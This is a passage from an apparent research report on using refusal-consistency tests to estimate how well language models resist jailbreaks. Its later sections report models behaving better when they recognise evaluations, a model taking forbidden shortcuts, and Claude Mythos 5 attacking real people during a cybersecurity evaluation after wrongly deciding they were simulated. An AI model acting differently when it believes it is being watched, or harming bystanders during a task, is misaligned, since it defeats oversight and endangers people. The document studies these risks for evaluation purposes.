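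Developers could also use the results to decide which requests to attack most. Requests that the model refuses inconsistently are probably the quickest to break, but no study has tested this directly, and attacking only those would miss weaknesses in requests that it refuses consistently. A sensible compromise is to put half the effort into inconsistently refused requests and half into a random selection of all requests. The random half gives an unbiased attack success rate, and comparing inconsistently and consistently refused requests within it shows whether inconsistency predicts attack success for that model.

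The evidence doesn't support using a consistency test to certify a model as safe. Wrongly certifying a dangerous model could expose many people to it, and passing the test doesn't limit how often optimised attacks could succeed. The test can still justify withholding a certificate, because a model that gives dangerous answers to ordinary rewordings is unsafe even without an attack.

### Training to the test

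Once a consistency score affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to train for it. If a model learns to refuse harmful requests in more wordings, it becomes safer against casual rewording, but its score may no longer indicate how well it resists attacks. The Qwen2.5 model that gave one stock response almost every time would have done very well on such a test, yet attacks on it succeeded for 44% of requests.

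An outside tester can make this harder by keeping the requests private and writing new ones for each round. New requests are needed because a developer can read any that are sent to a model on its own servers. The tester should also run full attacks on a few models each year to check whether consistency scores still predict attack success.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure of this from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2,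 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of both. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

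If models comply with fewer harmful requests when they recognise a test, a consistency test will make them look safer than they are. A set of blunt harmful requests is easy to recognise as a test, although sending each prompt in a new conversation prevents the model from seeing the repetition. Attack tests have the same problem. If recognition lowers compliance by a similar amount in both tests, the ranking of models may stay the same even though the measured compliance rates are too low. If models recognise one test more easily than the other, the correlation between their results could disappear.

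A tester can add a sentence like peralice's to a random half of the prompts and see whether refusals increase. An increase would show that the model behaves differently when the prompt indicates a test. No increase would be harder to interpret, because recognising a test might not change the model's behaviour, or the model might already have recognised this one without the added sentence. More realistic requests, perhaps adapted from real conversations, would make that early recognition less likely.

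When a model fails a test, the failure is informative even if the model recognised the test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the evaluation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated. In a consistency test, compliance with a harmful request should therefore count in full, while a refusal is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

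### Models that almost never comply

Current models may refuse plain harmful requests so reliably that a consistency test would find little variation to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 maintained high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

If a model complies with harmful requests 0.1% of the time, about four of its 4,000 responses will comply, so at most about four of the 200 requests will flip. When compliance is this rare and spread out, the flip rate is roughly the compliance rate multiplied by the number of responses per request, so it adds no information beyond the compliance rate.

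Even four compliant responses can show whether compliance is concentrated in a few requests. If every request were equally likely to produce a compliant response, the chance that at least two of the four came from the same request would be about 3%. Two from the same request therefore suggest a specific weakness worth investigating.

Raising the temperature does not reliably produce more variation. In Broadwater's preliminary tests, raising it from 0 to 1 increased Gemma's failure rate only from 5.5% to 7.6%. In the main test, three models' failure rates barely changed between 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to 3%. Testers who can see the model's word probabilities can do better by measuring how close a refusal came to being a harmful answer, as Jones and colleagues did for specific outputs.

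Another option is to put the requests in a mild jailbreak that sometimes succeeds, which turns the consistency test into a small attack test. For a model that almost never complies with plain requests, 50 varied attack prompts will probably reveal more about its vulnerability than another thousand paraphrases.
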